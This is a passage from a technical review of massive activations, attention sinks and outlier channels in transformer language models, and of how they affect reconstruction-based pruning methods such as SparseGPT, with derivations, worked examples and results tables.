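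Gates don't always work this well. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), both 124-million-parameter models with only a gate kept a sink at the first position. Adding an extra softmax entry that corresponds to no token removed the sink, lowering the attention on the first position to 0.5%. Su and colleagues added output gates to the full-attention layers of small hybrid models with 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The activations shrank greatly, but small peaks remained just before each full-attention layer. The public Qwen3.5 models also have such gates and show the same pattern. The gates may be one reason three of the four models that did not meet the 2024 criterion for massive activations belong to that family.

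### Spikes and sinks come apart

The GPT-2 experiments removed outliers by changing attention, which makes massive activations and attention sinks seem like one phenomenon. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training a series of 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models, most on 100 billion tokens, and changing one part of the design or training at a time. In the table, the sink ratio measures how many heads have a sink.

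| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate for each head, computed from the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
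| Gate for each head, the same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Attention layers in place of feedforward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

Changing the normalisation cut the largest activation by a factor of 7 to 40 but left most of the attention sinks in place. Training only on later positions removed most of the sinks but increased the largest activation tenfold. Large activations and attention sinks therefore don't depend on each other, even though one produces the other in ordinary models.

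These results are hard to reconcile with An and colleagues' claim that softmax is the root cause of the outliers. DynamicTanh squashes each channel separately, so it can't turn one huge entry into a nearly constant vector. The model that used it still had softmax and had more sinks than the baseline, yet its largest activation was only 153. Softmax explains why heads have sinks, but models seem to use huge activations to make them because of pre-normalisation, which normalises only the copy that enters each block. Pre-normalisation doesn't limit what a block can add to the stream, and it turns a large enough entry into a stable signal. Once the entry dominates its vector, further growth barely changes the normalised result, which may be why sinks didn't increase in the model without weight decay even though its peak activation tripled.

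Some of these changes only shrank the outliers. A peak of 520 may still count as massive under the 2024 definition, depending on the median. But all three changes to normalisation gave slightly lower perplexity than the baseline. Large activations of the usual size are therefore avoidable at this scale, judging by perplexity alone.

In the same experiments, heads with sinks attended mostly to nearby tokens, and sinks became rare when training gave no weight to predictions early in a text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that a sink lets a head use the local context and ignore the rest, which amounts to a gate that depends on the input. This agrees with the scaling account and explains why an explicit input-dependent gate makes the sink unnecessary, while a fixed gate doesn't.

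### The layer where the values first appear

Massive activations appear suddenly, in a layer that Shi, Wang and colleagues, in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), call the Massive Emergence Layer. In Qwen3-4B it is layer 7. Before that layer, the first token looks much like any other. In layer 7, the learned gains of the RMSNorm before the feedforward block enlarge it more than other tokens, and the feedforward block then enlarges it by a factor of hundreds. Attention sinks begin in the next layer. Shi and colleagues conclude that the feedforward block is the main cause and that the normalisation before it controls the scale.

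Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the effect to a single input channel of that block, which is channel 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In their main example, its value for the first token was 8.8, while every other channel stayed below 2 in magnitude. They then fed the block random vectors. When they moved the largest random value to channel 894, the block produced massive activations, but when they moved it to channel 0 or 1,742, it did not. Once the value $x$ in that channel is large, the block's output grows roughly as $x^2$, so a moderate input can produce an output in the hundreds. They found such a channel in six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

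Sun, Canziani and colleagues had also described the block as a quadratic amplifier, but they assumed that its SiLU function passes the values of these tokens through almost unchanged. Mao and colleagues tested that assumption in their six models and found it approximately true only in LLaMA2-7B. The growth is still quadratic without it, because SiLU suppresses some of the intermediate values and passes the large positive ones.

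Their last experiment makes the single-channel account look less complete. They overwrote channel 894 of the first token and measured the average share of attention that the token received in the next layer. The normal share was 0.89. It stayed there for every setting down to −2.5, a range that includes zero, and fell to 0.46 at −7.5 and below, where the massive activations also disappeared. So a large value in the channel can create massive activations and a very negative one can prevent them, but the first token's sink doesn't depend on the channel being large. The 0.46 also overstates the remaining sink, because the first token always gets extra attention in a short text. In a ten-token sentence, heads that spread their attention evenly would give it an average of 0.29.

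This work explains how a trained model produces its outliers, but not why training leads to them. Mao and colleagues say they cannot explain why one channel takes on this role. In the 7-billion-parameter experiments, a model with no feedforward blocks still reached a peak of 637, which built up gradually over many layers. A particular feedforward layer is the usual source because it can produce outliers in one step, while other designs produce them slowly.

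### Outlier channels may have other causes

The softmax account concerns a few tokens, so it doesn't directly explain the channels that Dettmers and colleagues found, which are large at up to three quarters of all positions. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) offers a parallel explanation based on normalisation. Suppose a vector has 4,096 channels, all of size 1. If one of them rises to 64, the root mean square rises from 1 to about 1.41, and normalisation makes every other channel about 29% smaller when it enters the next block. One large channel can therefore scale down the rest of a token's vector, much as a sink scales down a head's output.

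The paper tests this by moving the large values into the model's parameters. A learned vector multiplies the channels before RMSNorm, so one channel can dominate the normalisation and rescale the others without being large in the residual stream. In a model that uses 1.7 billion of its 24.6 billion parameters for each token, the peak activation fell from 1,960 to 988, and no single channel stayed large throughout.

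The choice of optimiser also affects outliers. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) trained GPT-2 models with several optimisers and measured the kurtosis of the activations, which is about 3 for a normal distribution and rises when a few values are extreme. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam (the usual choice), 70 with RMSProp and about 3 with plain stochastic gradient descent. Adam and RMSProp adjust the step size separately for each weight, so their updates depend on the choice of coordinate axes, unlike those of plain gradient descent. Outliers remained when the normalisation layers used one gain for all channels instead of a separate gain for each, so the separate gains can't be the sole cause.

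*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, which combines both ideas. It uses Muon, an optimiser that doesn't favour individual coordinates, a single gain in each normalisation layer, and a change that stops the embedding table from producing extreme values. A model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained this way on a trillion tokens, had no extreme outliers, though Muon alone was not enough to prevent them. This fits the earlier finding by Ahmadian and colleagues that training choices, rather than model size, decide whether outlier channels appear.

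### Artefact or needed function

Researchers disagree about whether massive activations serve a function. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call them an artefact of the architecture because they can be suppressed without measurable harm to the model. Vemula (2026) argues in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* that they do serve a function, and tested one version of the artefact view with a new design.

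The residual stream has two jobs. Layers use it as working memory, and the model reads its prediction from it at the end. If massive activations exist only because these jobs conflict, then separating them should make the outliers disappear. Vemula's design, Ledger Residuals, gives each token a scratch stream $D$, which layers can write to and erase, and a protected stream $C$, which they can only add to:

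$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,P(D_\ell)$$

Here $c_\ell$ is a learned gate and $P$ is a learned map. By the end of training, the model computes its prediction from $C$ alone. Vemula trained models with 160 million and 290 million parameters and compared channels by their average magnitude. The outlier ratio in the table is the largest channel's average magnitude divided by the median channel's. The concentration is the largest channel's magnitude at the first token divided by its magnitude over all tokens.

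| 290-million-parameter model | Outlier ratio | First-token concentration | Layers where the same channel is largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 | 92% |
| Standard, with normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 | 50% |
| Protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 | 58% |
| Protected stream, with a six times stronger penalty on additions | 6.3 | 4.69 | 96% |

The outlier reappeared in the protected stream. It was smaller than in the standard model but more concentrated on the first token, and the penalty meant to keep the stream clean increased that concentration. The smaller model's protected stream also had an outlier, with a ratio of 13, compared with 34 in the standard version. Vemula concludes that the model relies on this feature and rebuilds it wherever it takes its output from.

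The outlier in the protected stream may simply have been copied from the scratch stream. The map that carries the scratch stream's contents into the protected stream starts as the identity, and the largest channel is number 22 in both. The scratch stream still feeds ordinary softmax attention through ordinary pre-normalisation, so the softmax and pre-normalisation accounts both predict outliers there. The experiment counts against the idea that two conflicting jobs cause the outliers, but it hardly weakens Sun, Canziani and colleagues' version of the artefact view.

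It is also unclear how closely these outliers resemble massive activations. Their ratios of 7 to 34 are far below 1,000, although averaging over tokens lowers them. In the standard 290-million-parameter model, the outlier was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so it looks more like an outlier channel. Vemula trained each configuration only once and lists the models' small size as a limitation.

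*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) gives the functional explanation firmer support by proving that softmax transformers need sinks for a class of tasks in which the right behaviour depends on whether a trigger is present. However, the proof doesn't show that the sinks must come from huge activations, and it doesn't apply to designs that drop softmax.

In models that have already been trained, both strengthening and weakening the effect of outliers have slightly improved test scores. Su and colleagues took six hybrid models and kept the first token's large values high between full-attention layers, where they would normally fade. Mean accuracy on four retrieval tasks rose from 35.3% to 37.1%. Shi and colleagues weakened the effect in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B by masking some of the channels that enter attention, and its average over five tests rose from 64.4%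 to 64.9%. Neither experiment shows how a model would perform if it had been trained without outliers.

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a "function". Nobody disputes that zeroing massive activations ruins some trained models. The training experiments suggest that attention heads need a way to contribute less when they have little to add, but extreme activations seem to be only one of several ways to meet that need. A model can also use a gate, an extra softmax entry or a sink without huge values.

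### What removal would mean for pruning

If a layer's inputs were all of similar size, the size of a weight would be a much better guide to its effect on the output. Magnitude pruning should then do less damage, and methods that use calibration data should have a smaller advantage over it.

An and colleagues tested the first prediction most directly. They removed the smallest 50% of the weights from two of their GPT-2 models, and separately rounded the weights to 8 bits, then measured perplexity on WikiText.

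| Model | Original | Weights rounded to 8 bits | 50% magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 | 27.24 | 93.44 | 7,235.68 |
| GPT-2 with explicit scaling | 26.95 | 29.22 | 39.47 |

With explicit scaling, which added less than 0.1% to the number of parameters, perplexity rose by 46% instead of the model collapsing completely. The difference is large, but it comes from one pair of small models, and the standard one seems unusually fragile. In Vemula's experiments, rounding weights to 8 bits did not raise perplexity, and rounding them to 4 bits raised it by about 1.3% whether or not the design had reduced the outliers. The rounding methods may differ, but a baseline that fails at 8 bits is likely to exaggerate the benefit of any fix. The test also doesn't separate the effect of having no outliers from the scaling factor's other effects on the weights. Pruning the two GPT-2 variants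 that have a bias but still develop outliers would have helped separate them.

The second prediction seems to be untested. An and colleagues did not try Frantar and Alistarh's method or any other that uses calibration data, and published results for such methods on models trained to avoid outliers are hard to find. Models with gated attention, such as Qwen3.5, would be natural ones to test.

A fair test would also need to measure outlier channels. Most removal experiments report the largest single activation, which adds far less to a channel's total over the calibration text than the many large values in an outlier channel do. A design could therefore remove the spikes and still leave a pruning method with nearly the same uneven inputs. Outlier-Safe Pre-Training and the work on optimisers may matter more for pruning than the better-known work on sinks. But all of these changes have to be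 made during training, so they can't help the many existing models that already have outliers.

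## How pruning by layer reconstruction error works

A pruning method for existing models has to work with their outliers in place. The best-known methods minimise the reconstruction error of each weight matrix separately. Frantar and Alistarh write the problem for one linear layer as

$$\min_{M,\,\hat W}\ \lVert WX - (M\odot\hat W)\,X\rVert^2$$

The mask $M$ has the same shape as $W$, with a 0 for each weight to remove and a 1 for each weight to keep. $\hat W$ holds new values for the kept weights. The squared norm sums the squared change in each output over all calibration tokens.

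Finding the best $M$ and $\hat W$ together is NP-hard. A single row of 4,096 weights has more than $10^{1200}$ possible masks at 50% sparsity, too many to try. But once the mask is fixed, finding the best $\hat W$ is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. Practical methods therefore choose the mask by a faster rule and then adjust the remaining weights, or alternate between the two.

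The problem also splits by rows. Row $i$ of $W$ affects only output $i$, so the total error is a sum of separate errors, one per row. If $w$ is one row, written as a column vector, and $\delta$ is the change to it, the error for that row is

$$\lVert \delta^\top X\rVert^2 = \delta^\top H\,\delta, \qquad H = XX^\top$$

The layer Hessian $H$ depends only on the layer's inputs, so pruning starts with the same $H$ for every row of the weight matrix. The diagonal entry $H_{jj}$ is the sum of the squared activations of channel $j$ over the calibration text, so an outlier channel produces one very large diagonal entry. An off-diagonal entry $H_{jk}$ is far from zero when channels $j$ and $k$ tend to be large at the same tokens.

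### The cost of removing one weight

In the early 1990s, Hassibi and Stork worked out how much error remains after removing one weight and adjusting all the others to compensate. They called their method Optimal Brain Surgeon and described it in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*.

Removing weight $m$ forces $\delta_m = -w_m$ and leaves the other entries of $\delta$ free. To minimise $\delta^\top H\delta$ under that constraint, one adds a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$:

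$$\delta^\top H\,\delta + \mu\,(\delta_m + w_m)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\delta = -\tfrac{\mu}{2}H^{-1}e_m$, where $e_m$ has a 1 in position $m$ and zeros elsewhere. The constraint then requires $\tfrac{\mu}{2} = w_m/[H^{-1}]_{mm}$. Substituting this back gives the compensation update and the error that remains after it:

$$\delta = -\frac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}\,H^{-1}_{:,m}, \qquad \varepsilon_m = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}$$

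Hassibi and Stork's formula for the increase in error from removing a weight has an extra factor of ½. It disappears here because the exact matrix of second derivatives of the layer error is $2XX^\top$, and the 2 cancels the ½.

The term $[H^{-1}]_{mm}$ is easier to interpret when rewritten. By a standard result on least squares,

$$\varepsilon_m = w_m^2\,\lVert X_m\rVert^2\,(1-R_m^2)$$

where $X_m$ is the row of $X$ for channel $m$ and $R_m^2$ is the share of its squared activations that a weighted sum of the other channels can reproduce. A weight is therefore expensive to remove if it is large, if its input is large, and if no combination of other inputs can stand in for that input. Without compensation, the cost is just $w_m^2\lVert X_m\rVert^2$. Sun and colleagues base their own method, Wanda, on the square root of this simpler cost.

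Magnitude pruning ranks weights correctly if $H$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that all inputs are equally large and uncorrelated. Hassibi and Stork rejected that assumption long before anyone described outlier channels. The earlier Optimal Brain Damage method allowed inputs to differ in size but ignored the correlations between them, which were strong in every problem Hassibi and Stork studied.

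One test of Optimal Brain Surgeon used a network with nine weights that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage each removed a weight that the network needed, and retraining could not correct the resulting error. Optimal Brain Surgeon removed a different weight, and its update to the remaining weights brought the error back to zero without retraining.

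Hassibi and Stork applied their formulas to the loss of a whole network, where the formulas are only approximate because they assume that training has reached a minimum and ignore terms beyond the second order. Frantar, Singh and Alistarh (2022) point out in *Optimal Brain Compression* that the formulas are exact for a single linear layer, because the layer's error is quadratic and starts at its minimum of zero. Repeatedly removing the weight that increases the error least and updating the rest is still greedy, so it can miss the best set of weights to remove.

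### A neuron with one outlier input

Sun and colleagues' two-input neuron showed why input size matters, but it had only one token and no compensation. Suppose instead that a neuron has weights of 0.1 and 0.5, and that over the calibration text its inputs have norms of 60 and 1 and a correlation of 0.9. (The norm is the square root of the summed squares, and the correlation here is the dot product of the two inputs divided by both norms.) Then

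$$H = \begin{pmatrix}3600 & 54\\ 54 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \frac{1}{684}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -54\\ -54 & 3600\end{pmatrix}$$

and the formulas give these results:

| | Remove the first weight (0.1) | Remove the second weight (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Error before compensation | 36 | 0.25 |
| Error after compensation | 6.84 | 0.0475 |
| New value of the other weight | 5.9 | 0.1075 |

Magnitude pruning removes the first weight because it is smaller, but this causes 144 times as much error as removing the second, with or without compensation. The neuron's summed squared output is 41.65. Removing the first weight loses 86% of that before compensation and 16% after it, while removing the second loses 0.6% and 0.1%.

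With two inputs, compensation always reduces both errors by the same factor, here $1-0.9^2 = 0.19$, so it cannot change which weight can be removed with less error. With more inputs, the factors can differ. Suppose a third channel could reproduce all but 0.01% of the first channel's squared activations. Removing the first weight would then leave an error of at most 0.0036, so that weight could become the better one to remove despite its large input.

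The update can also change the remaining weights a lot. If the first weight is removed, the second has to grow from 0.5 to 5.9 because its input is much smaller than the first weight's.

### SparseGPT

Applying Optimal Brain Surgeon to a large matrix is expensive because $H^{-1}$ has to change after each removal. A weight that is already zero can't help to compensate for the next one, so its row and column must drop out of $H$ before the inversion. Deleting them from $H^{-1}$ instead gives the wrong answer. Frantar and colleagues showed how to correct the inverse cheaply, with one step of Gaussian elimination:

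$$\left(H_{-p}\right)^{-1} = \left(H^{-1} - \frac{1}{[H^{-1}]_{pp}}\,H^{-1}_{:,p}\,H^{-1}_{p,:}\right)_{-p}$$

Here the subscript $-p$ means "with row and column $p$ removed". This made it possible to prune ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, in a little over an hour on one GPU. But different rows of the weight matrix lose different weights, so each row soon needs its own inverse. For a transformer, the total time grows with the fourth power of the model's width.

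Frantar and Alistarh designed SparseGPT to avoid this. It goes through the columns of $W$ from left to right. When it removes a weight in column $j$, it adjusts only the weights to the right of that column in the same row, so the weights it keeps in column $j$ never change afterwards. The columns available for compensation are therefore the same for every row, whichever weights it has already removed. This lets all rows share the same sequence of inverse Hessians, and the running time grows with the cube of the width. For a model with 4,096 channels, that reduces the running time by a factor of roughly 4,000.

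SparseGPT computes the whole sequence in advance from a Cholesky decomposition, $H^{-1} = LL^\top$, where $L$ is zero above its diagonal. Su and Wang (2026), in *ROSE*, give a short proof that this works. If $H_{j:,j:}$ is the part of $H$ that covers column $j$ and everything to its right, then

$$\left(H_{j:,j:}\right)^{-1} = L_{j:,j:}\,L_{j:,j:}^\top$$

The top-left entry of this inverse is $L_{jj}^2$, so removing a weight $w$ in column $j$ increases the reconstruction error by $w^2/L_{jj}^2$. This shortcut requires fixing the order of the columns before pruning starts.

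SparseGPT adds a small constant to every diagonal entry of $H$ before inverting it, because otherwise the inverse may not exist, for example if one channel is an exact copy of another. The constant is 1% of the average diagonal entry, and Frantar and Alistarh found that anything from 0.1% to 10% worked about equally well. Outliers raise the constant by raising this average. In a layer with 4,096 channels, six channels with 1,200 times the usual squared activations would nearly triple the average, but the constant would still be only about 3% of an ordinary channel's diagonal entry.

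In the two-input neuron, SparseGPT's fixed column order increases the pruning error. Removing the first weight would give an error of 6.84 after adjusting the second to compensate. Removing the second gives an error of 0.25, because no weights remain to its right to compensate. SparseGPT still correctly removes the second weight, but if the columns were in the opposite order, it would remove the same weight with an error of 0.0475.

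Su and Wang found this effect in real layers. In the first attention output matrix of LLaMA2-7B, large weights are concentrated in certain columns, and the error jumps when SparseGPT reaches a late block of columns that contains many of them. The earlier they pruned that block, the lower the final error was. Their method, ROSE, estimates the losses first and prunes the columns with the largest losses early, while many weights remain to compensate. In the second layer's attention output matrix, it lowered the relative error at 70% sparsity from 8.8% to 7.2%.

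The effect on the whole model was smaller. Perplexity at 70% sparsity fell from 27.68 to 26.38 for LLaMA2-7B. For LLaMA3-8B, it fell from 203 to 172 at 80% sparsity but rose at 60%, from 15.23 to 15.50.

SparseGPT's shortcuts seem to matter little at moderate sparsity. In the first half of OPT-2.7B at 50% sparsity, Frantar and Alistarh found that its layer errors were typically about 20% higher than those of an exact solution for the same masks. The main exceptions were early attention output matrices, the type in which Su and Wang later found uneven columns.

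*OPTIMA* (Mozaffari, Kushnir and colleagues, 2025) solved the least-squares problem for SparseGPT's masks to within a small tolerance. On LLaMA-3.1-8B at 50% sparsity, average accuracy over six tests was 57.02% both with the resulting weights and with SparseGPT's own. The solver took 40 hours, while SparseGPT took about five minutes.

### Why SparseGPT chooses masks in blocks

AdaPrune, an earlier method, chooses the mask by magnitude before adjusting any weights. Frantar and Alistarh wanted to choose it during pruning because the updates can change the weights substantially, so removing a weight that would have added little error at the start may add much more later.

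Suppose SparseGPT processed each column by removing the 50% of its weights whose removal adds the least error. Every weight in a column has the same $L_{jj}$, so these would be the smallest weights. This is magnitude pruning within each column, and the Hessian would have no influence on the choice. Frantar and Alistarh write that this is a particular problem for large language models, which have a few highly sensitive outlier features. A column that multiplies an outlier channel would lose as many weights as any other.

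SparseGPT chooses the mask for 128 columns at a time. It scores every weight in the block by $w^2/L_{jj}^2$, marks the lowest-scoring half for removal, and then works through the columns one by one, updating the weights to the right. It scores the next block using the updated weights. Only the block as a whole has to reach 50% sparsity, so an outlier column can keep all its weights if the other 127 columns lose an average of 50.4% of theirs.

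For 2:4 sparsity the blocks are only four columns wide, so SparseGPT can fully protect at most two outlier columns in each.

Frantar and Alistarh tested different block sizes on OPT-2.7B. Choosing the mask one column at a time gave clearly worse perplexity than using blocks of a few hundred columns. Blocks of 4,096 or more were also clearly worse, presumably because most of the mask is then chosen before the updates it should take into account. The single-column result fits the outlier explanation but doesn't confirm it, because equal sparsity in every column would also do harm if ordinary columns differed moderately in importance. The experiment did not measure what happened to the outlier columns.

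### What squared error does to outliers

Pruning by layer reconstruction error tends to keep the weights applied to outlier channels, even though these channels make up a tiny share of a layer's inputs. The error is squared and summed over the layer's outputs, and removing a weight generally adds more to it when that weight's input is large.

In the rough figures given earlier, an outlier channel has about 1,200 times the summed squared activations of an ordinary one. Before compensation, removing a weight of 0.001 on the outlier channel therefore changes the output as much as removing a weight of about 0.035 on an ordinary channel. Magnitude pruning would remove the smaller weight first. Wagner, Roux and colleagues explain the failure of magnitude pruning the same way in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025).

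Compensation weakens this protection if outlier channels can reproduce one another's activations. This is plausible because most of them keep the same sign and are large at many of the same tokens. But even if the other channels could reproduce 90% of an outlier's squared activations, the remaining 10% would still be about 120 times an ordinary channel's total.

Weights on channels with massive activations get much less protection, because such a channel had only about four times the ordinary sum of squares in the earlier estimate. Removing a weight on one of these channels adds as much error as removing an ordinary weight twice its size, compared with 35 times its size for the outlier channel. In LLaMA2-7B, the two channels with massive activations also seem to spike together in a nearly fixed ratio, so each can partly replace the other, which reduces the error further.

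These conclusions follow from the formula, and direct measurements are hard to find. A useful test would compare how many weights remain after pruning in the columns that multiply outlier features with how many remain in other columns of the same matrix. The formula also accounts only for a layer's inputs, so it weights errors in every output channel equally, regardless of how later layers use that channel.

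### Results on OPT and on newer models

The first large-scale evidence for SparseGPT came from OPT-175B, one of the largest open models at the time. Magnitude pruning could remove about 10% of the model's weights before the damage became significant, and the model collapsed beyond 30%. SparseGPT removed 50 to 60% of the weights with little loss. The gap between the two methods was smaller on BLOOM-176B, a model of almost the same size, which tolerated magnitude pruning up to about 30% sparsity and SparseGPT up to about 50%.

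Frantar and Alistarh also pruned the rest of the OPT family. The table gives perplexity on WikiText.

| OPT model | Original | Magnitude, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% | SparseGPT, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 27.66 | 193 | 36.85 | – |
| 350M | 22.00 | 97.8 | 31.58 | – |
| 1.3B | 14.62 | 17,000 | 17.46 | – |
| 2.7B | 12.47 | 265 | 13.48 | 17.18 |
| 6.7B | 10.86 | 969 | 11.55 | 14.20 |
| 13B | 10.13 | 12,000 | 11.17 | 12.96 |
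| 30B | 9.56 | 168 | 9.79 | 10.90 |
| 66B | 9.34 | 4,200 | 9.32 | 10.09 |
| 175B | 8.35 | 43,000 | 8.21 | 8.74 |

Larger models lose less accuracy when pruned with SparseGPT. At 50% sparsity, perplexity on WikiText rises by 33% in the smallest OPT model and by 8% in the 2.7-billion-parameter model, and it falls slightly in the two largest. The trend has exceptions, since perplexity rises more in the 13-billion-parameter model than in the 6.7-billion one. The small improvements in the largest models are specific to WikiText. On C4, the perplexity of OPT-175B rises from 10.13 to 10.36. Frantar and Alistarh suspect that larger models have more parameters than they need, but they did not test this.

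AdaPrune uses a magnitude mask but adjusts the remaining weights, which lowered OPT-1.3B's perplexity from 17,000 to 32.5. SparseGPT reached 17.5 by also choosing a better mask and solving for the new weights more accurately. At least at this size, a poor mask can still give a working model if the remaining weights compensate for it.

Newer models are harder to prune. At 50% sparsity, SparseGPT raised the perplexity of OPT-6.7B by 6%. When Mozaffari and colleagues applied it to LLaMA-3.1-8B, perplexity rose by 59%, from 5.84 to 9.30, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.6% to 51.3%. Su and Wang ran SparseGPT on several models at 70% sparsity:

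| Model | Original perplexity | SparseGPT, 70% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | 27.68 | 5.1 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.88 | 19.78 | 4.1 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 3.32 | 9.34 | 2.8 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 6.14 | 40.48 | 6.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.32 | 21.48 | 4.0 |

Within the LLaMA2 family, larger models again lose less when pruned, but LLaMA3-8B loses more than the slightly smaller LLaMA2-7B. *GPTailor* (2025) found the same difference when removing whole layers, and attributes it to training. LLaMA3 models were trained on 15 trillion tokens, about seven times as many as LLaMA2, which may leave less redundancy in the weights. This explanation is plausible, but the two generations also differ in other ways, including vocabulary and attention design.

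In newer model families, larger models still lose less accuracy when pruned. Mozaffari and colleagues found that pruning to 60% sparsity with SparseGPT cut the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B from 48.5% to 37.3% and that of Qwen2.5-14B from 67.8% to 60.3%. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen3 with a different kind of pruning, which removes whole structures. Removing 50% lowered average accuracy from 72.1% to 66.5% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 65.4% to 47.6% in the 4-billion-parameter model.

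At very high sparsity, adjusting one layer at a time is no longer enough. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) pruned 95% of the weights of LLaMA-2-7B. SparseGPT took 15 minutes on one GPU and left a perplexity of 5,619. SparseGPT with further training on 524 million tokens reached 18.75. The paper's own method, which removes weights gradually during training, reached 13.48 with the same number of tokens. Both training runs took about ten hours on four GPUs.

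## How a low reconstruction error can still give a worse model

A pruned layer can match the original closely on the calibration text and still do badly on other text. Its small errors can also grow in later layers. Experiments have measured several such failures in whole models. The role of outliers in these failures is mostly inferred from the compensation formulas, and few experiments test it.

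### Overfitting the calibration text

Shin, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models*, removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B and tried increasingly thorough ways of adjusting the rest. They trained the remaining weights on 256 passages of 1,024 tokens from C4, at first one block (a whole transformer layer, with both attention and feedforward parts) at a time. Next, they trained each block to match its output in the original model, so the training also corrected errors from earlier blocks. In the most thorough version, they trained overlapping pairs of neighbouring blocks together.

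The table gives results for masks from Wanda, which ranks weights by their size and the size of their inputs. The error is the mean squared difference at the output of the last block. Perplexity is averaged over three sets of text, and accuracy over seven tasks.

| Adjustment after pruning | Error on calibration text | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 9.77 | 54.2% |
| One block at a time | 1.33 | 9.02 | 55.1% |
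| One block at a time, matching the original model | 0.51 | 8.83 | 56.2% |
| Overlapping pairs, matching the original model | 0.38 | 9.18 | 55.9% |
| Original model, unpruned | – | 7.71 | 60.0% |

The last step cut the calibration error by a quarter but made the model worse. The error rose from 2.23 to 2.48 on WikiText, which was not in the calibration data, and from 1.98 to 2.31 on held-out text from C4. The calibration passages also came from C4, so the increase on C4 reflects overfitting, not a difference between kinds of text. Test errors rose in the same way with masks from SparseGPT and from magnitude pruning.

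The much smaller OPT-125M did not overfit. Training pairs of blocks lowered its error on both the calibration and test text. Shin and colleagues suggest that larger models overfit more easily when the amount of calibration text stays the same. Two models from different families are weak evidence, but a rough count of output values per weight also supports this. A block of LLaMA-7B keeps about 101 million weights after pruning, and the calibration text supplies about 1.07 billion output values to match, or about ten per weight. OPT-125M has 57 per weight. Training two blocks together doubles the number of weights but not the number of output values, so the figure for LLaMA-7B falls to five. Neighbouring tokens also resemble one another, which further reduces the effective amount of data.

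If too little calibration data is the problem, adding more should help. Shin and colleagues used the original model to generate 10,240 texts and added samples of them to the calibration set. Test error and perplexity fell as they added more. But this changed both the amount of text and its source, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered.

*RCPU* (Haruta, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) varied only the amount of calibration data. It removed whole columns from LLaMA-7B's weight matrices and refitted the remaining weights by least squares, with a penalty for moving them far from their original values. When the columns were chosen by a structured version of Wanda, refitting raised perplexity with 128 calibration samples and lowered it with 512.

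Haruta and colleagues' method only allows the update to rotate a layer's outputs, so it has far less freedom than least squares to fit the calibration text. With 512 samples it reduced perplexity less than least squares did, but at 20% pruning it had the higher average accuracy, 62.2% against 61.0%. The comparison is a little unfair to least squares, because the team chose the strength of the penalty in least squares by perplexity on the calibration text itself, which can't detect overfitting.

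Neither study separated outlier channels from the others. The reconstruction error that Shin and colleagues report is an average over all tokens and channels, so it doesn't show whether a few large activations account for much of it. Their results establish that layer-by-layer reconstruction can overfit, but not that outliers cause the overfitting.

### Compensation through an outlier channel

The earlier neuron with one outlier input shows how outliers could contribute to this problem. Its weights are 0.1 and 0.5, and its inputs have norms of 60 and 1 on the calibration text and a correlation of 0.9. Removing the second weight alone gives a reconstruction error of 0.25. Raising the first weight from 0.1 to 0.1075 to compensate reduces the error to 0.0475.

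Now suppose that on new text the inputs have the same norms but are uncorrelated. The removed weight still causes an error of 0.25. The change of 0.0075 in the other weight no longer cancels any of this, and it adds an error of its own:

$$0.25 + 0.0075^2\times 3600 = 0.4525$$

The compensated neuron is now 81% worse than one with no update. If the correlation is $r$ on the calibration text and $\rho$ on the new text, the error after compensation is

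$$0.25\,(1 - 2r\rho + r^2)$$

which is below 0.25 only if $\rho$ is more than half of $r$. In this example, compensation helps as long as the correlation stays above 0.45.

The formula does not include the size of the outlier, so compensating through an ordinary channel with the same correlation to the removed input would be just as risky, although that channel's weight would have to change by 0.45 instead of 0.0075. Outliers could still be worse in practice because one outlier channel can compensate for many removed weights in the same row. If that channel behaves differently on new text, all those corrections fail together.

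However, most outlier channels keep the same sign and are large at many tokens, so they behave somewhat like a constant. A constant can replace the average value of a removed channel but not its variation from token to token. Averages probably change less between texts than finer correlations do, so this failure is probably milder than the example suggests. Settling this would require measuring how the correlations between outlier channels and other channels change from one text to another, and published measurements are hard to find.

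The closest experiment is by Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *WLR*. They removed 20% of the input channels of $W_O$ and $W_{\text{down}}$ and adjusted the weights on the other channels to compensate. One version could adjust every remaining channel, while the other left the weights on outlier channels unchanged, defined as channels with a norm more than three times the layer's average. These outlier channels are inside the attention and feedforward parts, so they aren't the residual-stream outliers that Dettmers and colleagues described.

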